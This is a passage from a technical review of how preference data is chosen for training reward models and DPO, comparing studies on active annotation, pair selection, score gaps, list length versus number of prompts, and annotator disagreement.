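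In tests with simulated rankings, DopeWolfe ordered responses more accurately than random selection and two clustering methods, and lists of three gave better results than pairs. Thekumparampil and colleagues also tested it on real, complete rankings of 100 passages from two search datasets, where it beat random selection at every list length. Each of these rankings is a single fixed order, so the answers to a query always agree, and the test does not cover annotators who make mistakes.

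In Lee and colleagues' comparison, DopeWolfe learned about each prompt separately, but the method does not require this. Thekumparampil and colleagues describe how to extend the design to lists from many prompts, and ran it on 30,000 NECTAR questions with one shared set of weights.

### Asking about preferences that are still in doubt

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty everywhere, including where it is already clear which response is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that a developer needs only the sign of the reward gap to know which of two responses is better. Once the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, further labels for that pair are of little use, however wide the interval is.

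Their greedy rule picks the pair with the highest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

where $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the estimated reward gap and $D(z)$ is the half-width of its confidence interval. The table shows three pairs.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 2.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.09 | −0.01 |

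A rule based only on uncertainty would select pair 1 for annotation. Uncertainty sampling, a common alternative, would select pair 3, which has the smallest gap, although its order is already settled. The greedy rule selects pair 2, the only pair whose order is still in doubt.

Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large. Their example has $d$ pairs, each of which depends on its own feature. The reward gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200. The theorem concerns the widest-interval rule, which belongs to a related approach called G-optimal design. D-optimal design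 in the form used by Dope has the same weakness, because it maximises a determinant that here is the product of the shares, and so it would also split the budget evenly.

The saving matters for a reward model that must order every pair correctly, but much less for one that only has to pick good responses. In this example, the greedy rule uses about half its labels on one pair, and getting that pair wrong would lose only 0.1 units of reward.

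The experiments used human preferences from the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward on features from a frozen language model, Gemma 2 2B, and added 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design slowed down because it doesn't use the labels. However, their formula for it includes the current weight estimates, which are fitted to the labels. A better explanation seems to be that the formula doesn't depend on the sign of the gap.

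They then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the choices with two larger reward models. On average, the greedy rule beat every alternative, but its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals included zero. All these results are for pairs. A version for lists would need to score the whole list, as M-AUPO does.

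### Choosing rejected responses from a scored pool

Once a reward model has scored a pool of responses, the developer already knows which ones it prefers. The remaining question is which responses will improve the language model most when it trains on them. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, sampled 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with a reward model. They always kept the top response and tested three rules for choosing $k$ others to reject:

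- *BottomK* takes the $k$ responses with the lowest scores.
- *Coreset* groups the responses into $k$ clusters by meaning and takes the lowest-scoring response in each.
- *Opt-Select* looks for $k$ responses that lie close to as many poor responses as possible.

Opt-Select gives response $i$ the weight $w_i = e^{\bar r - r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score and $\bar r$ the average, and chooses the set $S$ that minimises

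$$\sum_i w_i \min_{j \in S} \|e_i - e_j\|,$$

where $e_i$ is a vector that represents the response's meaning. The toy example below places six responses on a line, with similar meanings close together, and applies each rule with $k = 2$.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| BottomK rejects | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Coreset rejects | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
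| Opt-Select rejects | | ✓ | | | ✓ | |

BottomK selects two similar responses and none from the second group. Opt-Select selects from both groups, but it takes a more central response instead of the worst one. The method assumes scores between 0 and 1, so the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest, and distance largely determines the choice.

The name Opt-Select refers to a theorem by Gupta and colleagues that its set of responses gives the highest expected reward. The theorem assumes that if training drives one response's probability to zero, the probability of any other response can be at most a constant times the distance between the two. But the theorem exempts the top response from this limit, so a policy could put all its probability on that response whichever others the developer rejects, and every set would then give the same expected reward. The cost instead measures how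 much probability poor responses could still keep in the worst case.

Models trained on the responses selected by Coreset also performed better than those trained on the responses selected by the supposedly optimal rule. The first three columns are win rates in per cent, and MT-Bench is scored out of ten.

| Selection | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
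| Best–worst pair, SimPO | 47.6 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| BottomK | 50.8 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 52.1 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 51.2 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

The first row also differs from the others in its loss and number of responses, so the comparison between BottomK and Coreset is the cleanest test of coverage. Coreset leads by 1.6 points on both AlpacaEval measures, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for a single win rate on 805 questions. Its lead of 4.1 points on Arena-Hard is more convincing. The results suggest that choosing a varied set of responses to reject helps, but they do not justify the added complexity of Opt-Select.

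### Similar wording and different quality

A preferred response may differ from a rejected one in tone, length and layout as well as in quality, and training can pick up any of these differences. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the difference is useful. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1},$$

where $r_w - r_l$ is the gap in reward-model score, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

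Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.030, 400 edits and a log-probability difference of 50. A second pair has a score gap of 0.025, 200 edits and a log-probability difference of 25. DCRM is about 1.7 times as high for the second pair, despite its smaller score gap, because its responses are much more alike.

Across the datasets that Huang and Goyal built, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate. The correlations for its parts were −0.51 for edits, −0.55 for log-probability difference and 0.43 for the score gap, so DCRM predicted the improvement only slightly better than log-probability difference alone. The datasets came from different models, which could affect both DCRM and the training results.

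A more direct test is to choose different pairs from the same responses. Huang and Goyal sampled five responses per prompt from the model being trained and compared the usual best–worst pair with the pair that had the highest DCRM. On Llama 3.2-1B, choosing by DCRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 18.9% to 20.3%. On Llama 2-7B, the length-controlled win rate hardly changed (22.36% to 22.41%) and the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 16.7% to 16.1%. They suggest that Llama 2's responses were already so similar that choosing a different pair could make little difference. Gains were larger when the two responses came from different models, but in that case the new pairs were also chosen from a larger pool than the old ones.

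They then removed each part of the measure in turn on Llama 2-7B. Without the score gap, the rule picks the most similar responses, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's 12.6%. Removing the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the other three scores. The measure therefore needs the score gap, but the evidence for including edit distance is mixed.

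### How far apart the scores should be

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, varied the gap in score between the two responses in a pair. They collected responses from 17 models, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score each from 0 to 9, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 30,000 pairs in each run. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average result over six benchmarks, 1.29 points above pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.42 points above pairs with a gap of 4 or more.

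The quality of the preferred response mattered more. With the same distribution of gaps, training on pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. This result also weakens the case against large gaps, because the gap experiment does not separate the effect of a large gap from the effect of a poor rejected response. On a scale from 0 to 9, a gap of at least 4 means that the rejected response scores 5 or less.

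He and colleagues later added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs. Moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, higher absolute scores by another 1.36, and pairing the model's own responses with those of other models by another 0.65. Choosing prompts on which different models' scores varied little added a further 1.07. Moderate gaps gave the smallest of the four improvements when the recommendations were added in this order.

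Both studies found a larger risk when a response's source predicts whether it is preferred. He and colleagues tested pairs containing one of the model's own responses and one from another model. When either source could be preferred, the average score over three benchmarks was 29.4. It fell to 23.4 when the model's own response was always preferred, and to 15.9 when it was always rejected, slightly below the untrained model's 16.9. Huang and Goyal compared two ways of labelling the same Gemma and Mistral responses. On Llama 3.2-1B, always preferring Gemma's response gave a length-controlled win rate of 10.3%, while following the reward model's choices gave 20.0%. If the source predicts the label, the model can reduce the loss by copying or avoiding a style instead of learning about quality.

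### Close pairs and distant pairs

These findings seem to conflict, partly because the comparisons serve different purposes. Zhao and Jun recommend asking about nearly equal responses, He and colleagues avoid both the closest and the most distant pairs, and many pipelines train successfully on the best and worst responses in a list.

For two responses with a reward gap $s$, let $p = \sigma(s)$ be the probability that the annotator chooses the better one. The Fisher information about the gap is the variance of the outcome, $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$, where the annotator is equally likely to choose either response. Pairs near this point also have the least reliable labels, since a single label is wrong with probability $1-p$.

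Pairs whose labels are correct only about half the time are the least useful for moving the model in the right direction. At the first step of DPO, each pair raises the log-probability of the labelled winner with weight ½ and lowers that of the loser with the same weight. If the label is correct with probability $p$, the average weight on the better response is $p/2 - (1-p)/2 = p - 1/2$, which is close to zero when $p$ is close to ½.

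| Worths of the two responses | $p$ | Information, $p(1-p)$ | Wrong labels | Average first push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.250 | No right answer | 0 |
| 2 to 1, as for A and B | 0.67 | 0.222 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 4 to 1, as for A and C | 0.80 | 0.160 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1% | 0.49 |

A reward model can still learn from a comparison whose label is wrong. When the worse of two responses sometimes wins, the model learns how close they are in quality, and it can combine labels from many pairs that involve the same features. DPO also fits probabilities to preferences and could average out errors with enough data. But a large language model that sees one label per pair has little to average over, and it may learn the errors.

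Even for a reward model, the information in a pair depends on the difference in features as well as closeness in reward. Information about the weights grows with the square of that difference, so comparing two identical responses gives none, even though $p = 1/2$. If there is one feature with a weight of 1, the feature difference equals the reward gap $s$, and the information is $s^2 p(1-p)$. This is zero at a gap of 0, 0.20 at 1, 0.44 at 2.4 and 0.28 at 4, so the most informative comparison is one that the better response wins 92% of the time. With several features, a developer can get even more information by pairing responses that differ a great deal but whose differences offset each other in reward, such as one with more worked examples and one with better sources.

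"Close" therefore has two meanings, and the methods treat them differently.

| Method | Stage | Preferred gap in reward | Preferred difference in features or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dope and DopeWolfe | Before labels | Not considered | Large, in directions not yet well measured |
| Zhao and Jun | Before further labels | Small compared with its uncertainty | Large where it adds uncertainty |
| DCRM | After scoring | Large | Small |
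| AIR | After scoring | Moderate | Not tested |
| AMPO | After scoring | Top response against poor ones | Rejected responses unlike one another |

The evidence for asking annotators about close pairs comes from linear reward models with few labels, so it does not support filling a DPO dataset with near-ties. The DPO experiments used existing scores, so they do not show which comparisons an annotator should make.

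The case against close pairs in training is also weaker than the case against very distant ones. He and colleagues attribute the poor results of close pairs to noise but did not measure how often the labels were wrong. The most distant pairs did worst by a wide margin, whereas the closest pairs should have done worst if wrong labels were the main problem. The distant pairs came from 17 models of varying quality, so many may have contrasted a good answer with an obviously bad one that the model being trained was already unlikely to write. The best and worst of several samples from one model are usually much more alike, which may explain why best–worst pairs work better than the AIR result suggests.

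When human rankings are noisy, keeping only pairs that the annotator ranked far apart exaggerates reward gaps, as keeping only best–worst pairs does. Choosing pairs by their features, or by scores from a separate model, avoids this bias.

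## More prompts or more responses per prompt

Collecting a ranking has three costs. The annotator reads the prompt, which takes the same time however many responses follow. The developer generates the responses, at a roughly fixed cost for each. The annotator then puts them in order, and this work grows faster than the length of the list. Write $c_0$ for the cost of reading a prompt, $g$ for the cost of generating a response and $r(K)$ for the cost of ranking K of them. If one annotator ranks each list, a budget $B$ then covers

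$$n = \frac{B}{c_0 + gK + r(K)}$$

prompts. Longer lists spread the cost of each prompt over more responses but leave money for fewer prompts.

Two simple models illustrate this trade-off. Their costs are invented, so whether the best list length rises or falls is more meaningful than its exact value.

### When only information counts

Suppose first that the developer wants as much information as possible and does not mind which prompts it comes from. A full ranking of K equally good responses carries information in proportion to $K - H_K$, as calculated earlier. For the ranking cost, take $K \log_2 K$, which is roughly the number of pairwise comparisons that an efficient sorting method makes. The unit of cost is then one comparison. If reading a prompt costs 5 units and generation is free, the information per unit of cost is

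$$\frac{K - H_K}{5 + K \log_2 K}.$$

This is 0.071 for a pair, 0.147 for a list of four and 0.173 for a list of six. It peaks at 0.185 when K is 11, but most of the benefit comes from the first few responses added to a pair, and a list of six already gives 93% of the peak value.

The best list length depends heavily on how long the prompt takes to read. If prompts took no time to read, pairs would be best, because each extra response makes the ranking harder and adds only limited information. If reading the prompt takes 1 unit of time, the best length is five. Long lists therefore suit long prompts, such as a contract to summarise, and short lists suit one-line questions. Generation costs also favour longer lists, because each response in a long list is used in more of the annotator's choices. Charging one unit per response for generation raises the best length from 11 to 14.

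This model makes two assumptions that favour long lists: that annotators rank eleven responses as carefully as two, and that learning more about one prompt is as useful as learning about another.

### When prompts differ from one another

Suppose the developer wants to know how much an extra worked example improves an answer. It may help a great deal with a maths question and be a nuisance when the user wants a quick fact. The effect on any one prompt is the average effect plus a deviation with variance $s_b$. A single comparison measures the effect on its own prompt with error variance $s_w$. With $n$ prompts and $m$ effective comparisons on each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

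$$\frac{s_b}{n} + \frac{s_w}{nm}.$$

The number of effective comparisons is the number of random pairwise comparisons that a ranking is equivalent to, such as 3.83 for a list of four. Longer lists reduce only the second term. A set of 100 prompts may be unusual however precisely the developer measures the effect on them, and only adding prompts reduces that error.

Let a prompt cost $c_p$ and an effective comparison cost $c_m$. The budget then covers $n = B/(c_p + c_m m)$ prompts, and the variance becomes

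$$\frac{1}{B}\left(s_b c_p + s_w c_m + s_b c_m m + \frac{s_w c_p}{m}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$. Their sum is smallest when

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_m}\cdot\frac{s_w}{s_b}}.$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many households to interview in each village. The formula gives longer lists when prompts are expensive or comparisons are noisy, and shorter lists when prompts differ greatly from one another.

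If both ratios equal 4, the best $m$ is 4, which is close to what a list of four responses provides. A variance ratio of 4 implies large differences between prompts. When two responses are about equally good and differ by one worked example, one comparison has a Fisher information of ¼, so $s_w$ is 4, and the ratio of 4 makes $s_b$ equal to 1. A worked example that doubles the odds of winning on the average prompt would then reduce them on about a quarter of prompts. If $s_b$ were only 0.1, the example would rarely reduce the odds, and the best $m$ would rise to 12.6, which takes a list of about nine responses.

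The table shows the budget each list length needs to reach the same precision, relative to the best length. The last column combines the two models, with a prompt cost of 5, a ranking cost of $K \log_2 K$ and a variance ratio of 4.

| Responses in the list | Effective comparisons | Only information counts | Prompts differ | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
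| 4 | 3.83 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 7.10 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 11 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.03 |

Once prompts differ this much, lists of eleven responses are no better than pairs for the same annotation budget. In the combined model, lists of three and four are almost equally good.

The theorems of Hajek and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues assume that one set of weights is exactly right everywhere, which corresponds to $s_b = 0$. Under that assumption, the error depends on the total number of responses that annotators rank, so prompts and responses seem interchangeable. How far a real reward model departs from the assumption has to be measured.

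A direct test would train copies of one language model on several plans with the same total budget, some with many prompts and short lists and others with fewer prompts and longer lists. The PPA experiments were not a direct test because their longer lists had a larger budget. The experiments that follow come closer to varying the number of prompts against list length, but they train reward models, robot controllers or search engines, or test existing reward models.

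### Best-of-N preference data

Many pipelines sample N responses to a prompt and pair the best one with either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, ask how large N should be when these pairs train a Bradley–Terry reward model and the judge never makes a mistake.

In their simplest case, the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same language model. The learned reward of a response $y$ is then, up to a constant,

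$$\log \frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)},$$

where the numerator is the probability that $y$ is the best of N samples and the denominator is the probability of drawing it in a single sample. Suppose a language model writes A, B and C equally often. The best of two samples is A with probability 5/9, B with probability 3/9 and C with probability 1/9, so the learned worths are in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1. The true worths of 4, 2 and 1 have no influence, since a judge without errors reveals only the order. The table applies the formula to larger values of N.

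| N | Learned worths of A, B and C | Share of pairs that compare B with C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 22% |
| 4 | 65, 15, 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 6,305, 255, 1 | 2% |

A larger N widens the learned gaps, so errors in the estimated rewards are less likely to reverse them. But it also makes comparisons between the weaker responses rare. Pukdee and colleagues call these two quantities *margin* and *connectivity*, and prove that margins grow in proportion to N while connectivity can shrink exponentially. The wider margins matter more when labels are scarce, but with many labels, estimation errors are already small and a larger N brings little further benefit. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are the main constraint and a small N when generation is.

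In the pipelines that developers use, the rejected response comes from the same N samples as the chosen one. The better response is therefore preferred in every pair, and an unrestricted reward model would widen the reward gaps without limit. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the rewards are bounded and the rejected response is drawn at random from the other samples, the learned gaps approach those of the simplest case as N grows. If the rejected response is the worst of the samples, the gaps instead approach those learned when it is the worst of N fresh samples.

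They first tested the advice on synthetic data with 16 possible responses. With few labels, larger values of N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more labels, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value, and with 131,072 labels it beat N = 8 by up to 10 per cent.

The second test used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 supplied the true preferences, and the learner was a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Larger values of N again did better with few labels. With many labels the differences mostly disappeared, but unlike on synthetic data, N = 2 never overtook the larger values. Training on 2,048 labels with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 labels with N = 2. The table compares what these two plans require, assuming that each label has its own prompt.

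| Cost | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and labels | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Generated responses | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons to find the best responses | 30,720 | 8,192 |

Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response. The last row therefore differs from the account by Pukdee and colleagues, who state that a tournament takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons. That would be four for N = 16 and would make the two plans equal, but four is the number of rounds. If the annotator compares responses in pairs, the plan with N = 16 is cheaper only when reading a prompt costs more than about 3.7 comparisons, and generation costs raise that threshold. Picking the best of 16 at a glance could be much cheaper, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest this may be possible with images.

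Some projects already have plenty of labels. For example, the reward model that supplied the preferences in this test was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Most of those pairs went through an automatic stage with no human annotation. According to Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, a large N would add little at that scale.

The loss of connectivity comes from keeping only one pair per list, so it isn't an argument against long rankings. A full ranking of eight responses also shows how the weaker ones compare. It takes more annotation work than finding the best response, but the developer has already generated all eight.

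Pukdee and colleagues also find that the choice of responses in the list matters. The learned gap between two responses grows with the share of samples whose quality lies between them. To separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, a developer should therefore include plenty of mediocre answers. They tested this with N = 4 and 512 labels per dataset, making responses in a chosen band of scores more or less common. On safety prompts, more low-scoring responses improved accuracy and more high-scoring ones clearly reduced it, as predicted. On grade-school maths, however, accuracy rose when they removed responses from the middle of the range. They explain that the language model's answers were already strong, so its middling answers scored higher than the wrong answers in the test. The explanation is plausible, but it shows that a developer needs to know the score distribution for the rule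 to be useful.

### Rankings of images for a simulated robot

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, varied list length when teaching a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. During training, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked camera images by how close the task was to completion. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the robot. Each run used 728 queries, however many images each query contained. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts over five runs.

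| Training | Images per query | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Full-ranking loss | 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Full-ranking loss | 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Full-ranking loss | 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| All-pairs loss | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| All-pairs loss | 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| All-pairs loss | 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 |

Long lists had no large advantage over pairs, even though a ranking of five equally good items gives more information than five pairwise comparisons under Plackett–Luce. Averaged over the three tasks, the success rate was 55% for pairs and between 45% and 60% for the list settings. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that in each task at least one list length was competitive with the other methods or better. But choosing the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours lists, since a developer would have to choose the length in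 advance.

The two losses did not differ reliably either. Their largest gap, 26% against 7% for pressing the button with five images, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple tests and 0.405 after. Standard errors ranged from 3 to 22 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Katkuri and colleagues also reduced the number of rankings on the drawer task with three images per query, from four per training round to one (182 in total). Average success fell from 74% to 49% with the full-ranking loss and from 83% to 55% with the all-pairs loss. Results also became erratic, with the five all-pairs runs succeeding 0%, 95%, 100%, 0% and 80% of the time. Collecting more rankings appears to have helped more than lengthening each one, but this comparison covers one task and one list length, and the plans did not use the same annotation budget.

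Each run had a single task description, so variation between prompts cannot explain the weak effect of list length. The model may have ranked similar images poorly, or something other than the reward model may have limited the robot's success.

### Responses per prompt in test sets

Developers face the same choice when they build a test set for reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) looked for the test set that best predicts how well a language model will perform after being optimised against a given reward model. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They used each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. They measured how closely a copy's test accuracy tracked the quality of the policy optimised against it. They obtained policies by best-of-n sampling,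 which picks the highest-scoring of several samples, and by training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

With two responses per prompt, the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.635 for best-of-n sampling and 0.642 for PPO. With five responses, the correlations rose to 0.656 and 0.671. These gains are small, and the five-response test sets contained more data, so Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of responses held constant. Adding responses per prompt was generally more useful than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

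The final comparison held the annotation budget constant, measured as the number of pairwise comparisons. A simulated annotator made noisy Bradley–Terry choices, and a sorting algorithm used these to rank each list. For best-of-n sampling, more responses per prompt still helped, but with a small budget the benefit faded quickly as lists grew. For PPO, more responses per prompt gave no significant advantage.

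Because this budget does not count the time spent reading prompts, it should favour short lists. The small advantage of longer lists for best-of-n sampling is therefore mildly surprising. It may arise because a test with several responses resembles best-of-n sampling, which chooses among several responses to one prompt.

Wen and colleagues also provide evidence that prompts from different domains are not interchangeable. With best-of-n sampling, policy quality on maths had a correlation of 0.610 with the reward model's accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.244 with its accuracy on coding prompts and 0.288 with its accuracy on general chat. Extra responses to coding prompts could not have made up for a lack of maths prompts in the test set. With PPO, however, accuracy on maths was a poor predictor even of results on maths.

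### An analogy from search

A further comparison comes from search, where queries correspond to prompts and relevant passages to responses. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a search model on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, with relevance labels from a language model. They kept the total number of relevant passages constant and varied the number of queries they spread them over. The first score below, the mean reciprocal rank, is higher when a relevant passage appears near the top of the first ten results. The second is the percentage of relevant passages that appear in the first 1,000 results.

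| Share of queries used | Relevant passages per query | Mean reciprocal rank | Found in first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 29.83 | 93.60 |
| 50% | 2 | 29.50 | 93.80 |
| 33.3% | 3 | 27.81 | 93.65 |
| 25% | 4 | 26.57 | 93.67 |

Using more queries clearly improved the top of the results but made almost no difference further down. Halving the number of queries to label two passages for each lowered the score by only 0.33 points, whereas the next step lowered it by 1.69. When Wang and colleagues quadrupled the budget to label four passages for every query, the first score rose only to 30.57.

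The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of extra queries. The model made three passes through the full set of queries but only five through the smallest set, so it trained less than half as much on the smallest set. The comparison also counts only passages, which ignores the effort of obtaining queries. A more important limitation is that a relevant passage shows only what a good result looks like for one query, while a ranking also shows how several responses compare.

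### Comparing answers to different prompts

An explicit reward model can learn from comparisons across prompts as well as within one, using a judgement that one answer suits its prompt better than another answer suits a different prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) questions whether every comparison must stay within one prompt, as the choice between more prompts and more responses per prompt assumes.

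Sun and colleagues' main argument is that annotators label pairs more accurately when the two responses answer different prompts. Two samples from one language model for the same prompt are often about equally good, so an annotator is close to guessing. Suppose the rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model then labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly. If average rewards also vary between prompts, with variance 3, the total variance across prompts is 4, and accuracy on pairs from different prompts rises to 77.8%. They prove that cross-prompt comparison never lowers average accuracy for a broad class of reward distributions, provided that accuracy depends only on the reward gap and rises with it at a diminishing rate.

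More accurate labels are not always more useful. Some of the extra gap comes from the prompts themselves, as when one is an easy question to which every answer is good. A language model cannot choose its prompts, so learning the differences between them does not improve its responses.

The experiments suggest that cross-prompt labels can still help. Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on 40,000 simulated labels, using responses from six language models to prompts from the Anthropic helpful and harmless datasets. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, because developers need reward models to compare responses to the same prompt. Training on cross-prompt labels led to better choices.

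The benefit was larger when the responses to each prompt were more similar. When each prompt had the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt training helped greatly. With the best and worst of ten, the advantage mostly disappeared. Randomly sampled pairs had reward gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data may often contain too little variation between responses to the same prompt.

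The result is less convincing for human annotators because the experiment used a simulated one. Its accuracy depended only on the reward gap, so comparing a poem with a bug fix was no harder than comparing two poems with the same gap. A person would have to judge two kinds of quality on one scale and might well make more mistakes. It is also doubtful whether the true rewards can be compared across prompts. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave an arbitrary constant in that prompt's rewards. If the reward model that supplied the labels learned from such comparisons, part of each gap between prompts may reflect the arbitrary constants it learned.

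Cross-prompt comparisons also require the annotator to read two prompts. In the information-only model, a same-prompt pair uses 7 units of the annotation budget and a cross-prompt pair uses 12, so each cross-prompt label would have to be worth about 1.7 same-prompt labels. DPO cannot use cross-prompt comparisons. If responses are too alike, a developer using DPO has to vary them instead, for example by sampling from several models while making sure that no model's answers always win.

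## Several annotators, disagreement and noisy rankings

A developer who has paid for one ranking of a list can buy a second annotator's ranking of the same list, or a first ranking of a new one. If all annotators' rankings follow the same Plackett–Luce model, the information in separate rankings adds up. A second ranking of A, B and C then adds as much information as the first, and so does a ranking of a new list whose responses differ in the same ways. The new list is usually the better purchase because it also covers another prompt.

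With lists of four responses and prompts that vary as much as in the earlier cost model (a variance ratio of 4), using two annotators on each of 50 prompts gives an estimate with 49% more variance than using one annotator on each of 100 prompts. Repetition saves the cost of generating 50 lists, but this makes up for the higher variance only if generating a list costs at least about 1.9 times as much as annotating it.

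This calculation assumes that annotators differ only by chance. If they differ in their values or in how carefully they work, repeated annotation can reveal things that single rankings cannot.

### Two groups with opposite preferences

Suppose half of the annotators always rank the responses A, B, C and the other half always rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. As with the two opposite rankings considered earlier, the all-pairs loss gives equal worths and the full-ranking loss favours B. With worths $a$, $b$ and $c$, the average full-ranking loss is

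$$-\frac12 \log\left[\frac{a}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{b}{b+c}\cdot\frac{c}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{b}{a+b}\right].$$

Swapping A and C leaves this unchanged, and the loss is convex in the rewards, so $a = c$ at the minimum. Setting both to 1 turns the bracket into the square of

$$\frac{b}{(b+1)(b+2)} = \frac{1}{b + 3 + 2/b},$$

which is largest when $b = \sqrt2$. The fitted model therefore expects B to come first 41% of the time, although no annotator ever puts it first. It gives the two orders that annotators actually return a combined probability of 34%, barely more than the 33% they would have with equal worths.

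When the Plackett–Luce model holds, both losses converge to the true rewards. Here no set of worths is correct, and the two losses converge to different approximations. The table gives the fitted worth of B when A and C have worth 1. In the last column, the groups are noisy. One group's rankings are drawn from worths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other's from worths of 1, 2 and 4.

| Loss | Each group always returns its order | Each group is noisy |
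|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full ranking | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Top choice only | 0 | 0.80 |

When the groups' rankings are noisy, all three responses have the same average reward, 0.69, so the all-pairs loss happens to be right to score them equally. If each group's ranking never varies, the rankings don't determine which response has the highest average reward. Suppose each group gives its favourite a reward of 2 and its last choice 0, so that A and C each average 1. B has the highest average if both groups give it 1.5 and the lowest if both give it 0.5, but the rankings are the same in both cases.

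A single response cannot please both groups. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study models that offer each user $k$ responses to choose from. They prove that, with probability at least $k/(k+1)$, a user will like one of $k$ samples from a suitable model at least as much as a single response from any rival model. They also prove that no method can guarantee a higher probability in general. If a model nearly always produces the majority's favourite response, extra samples add almost nothing because they are all alike.

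### What a pairwise fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what happens to a pairwise fit when no Bradley–Terry model is correct. For one prompt, their result is that the loss equals

$$C + \sum_{\{y,y'\}} f(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y \succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big),$$

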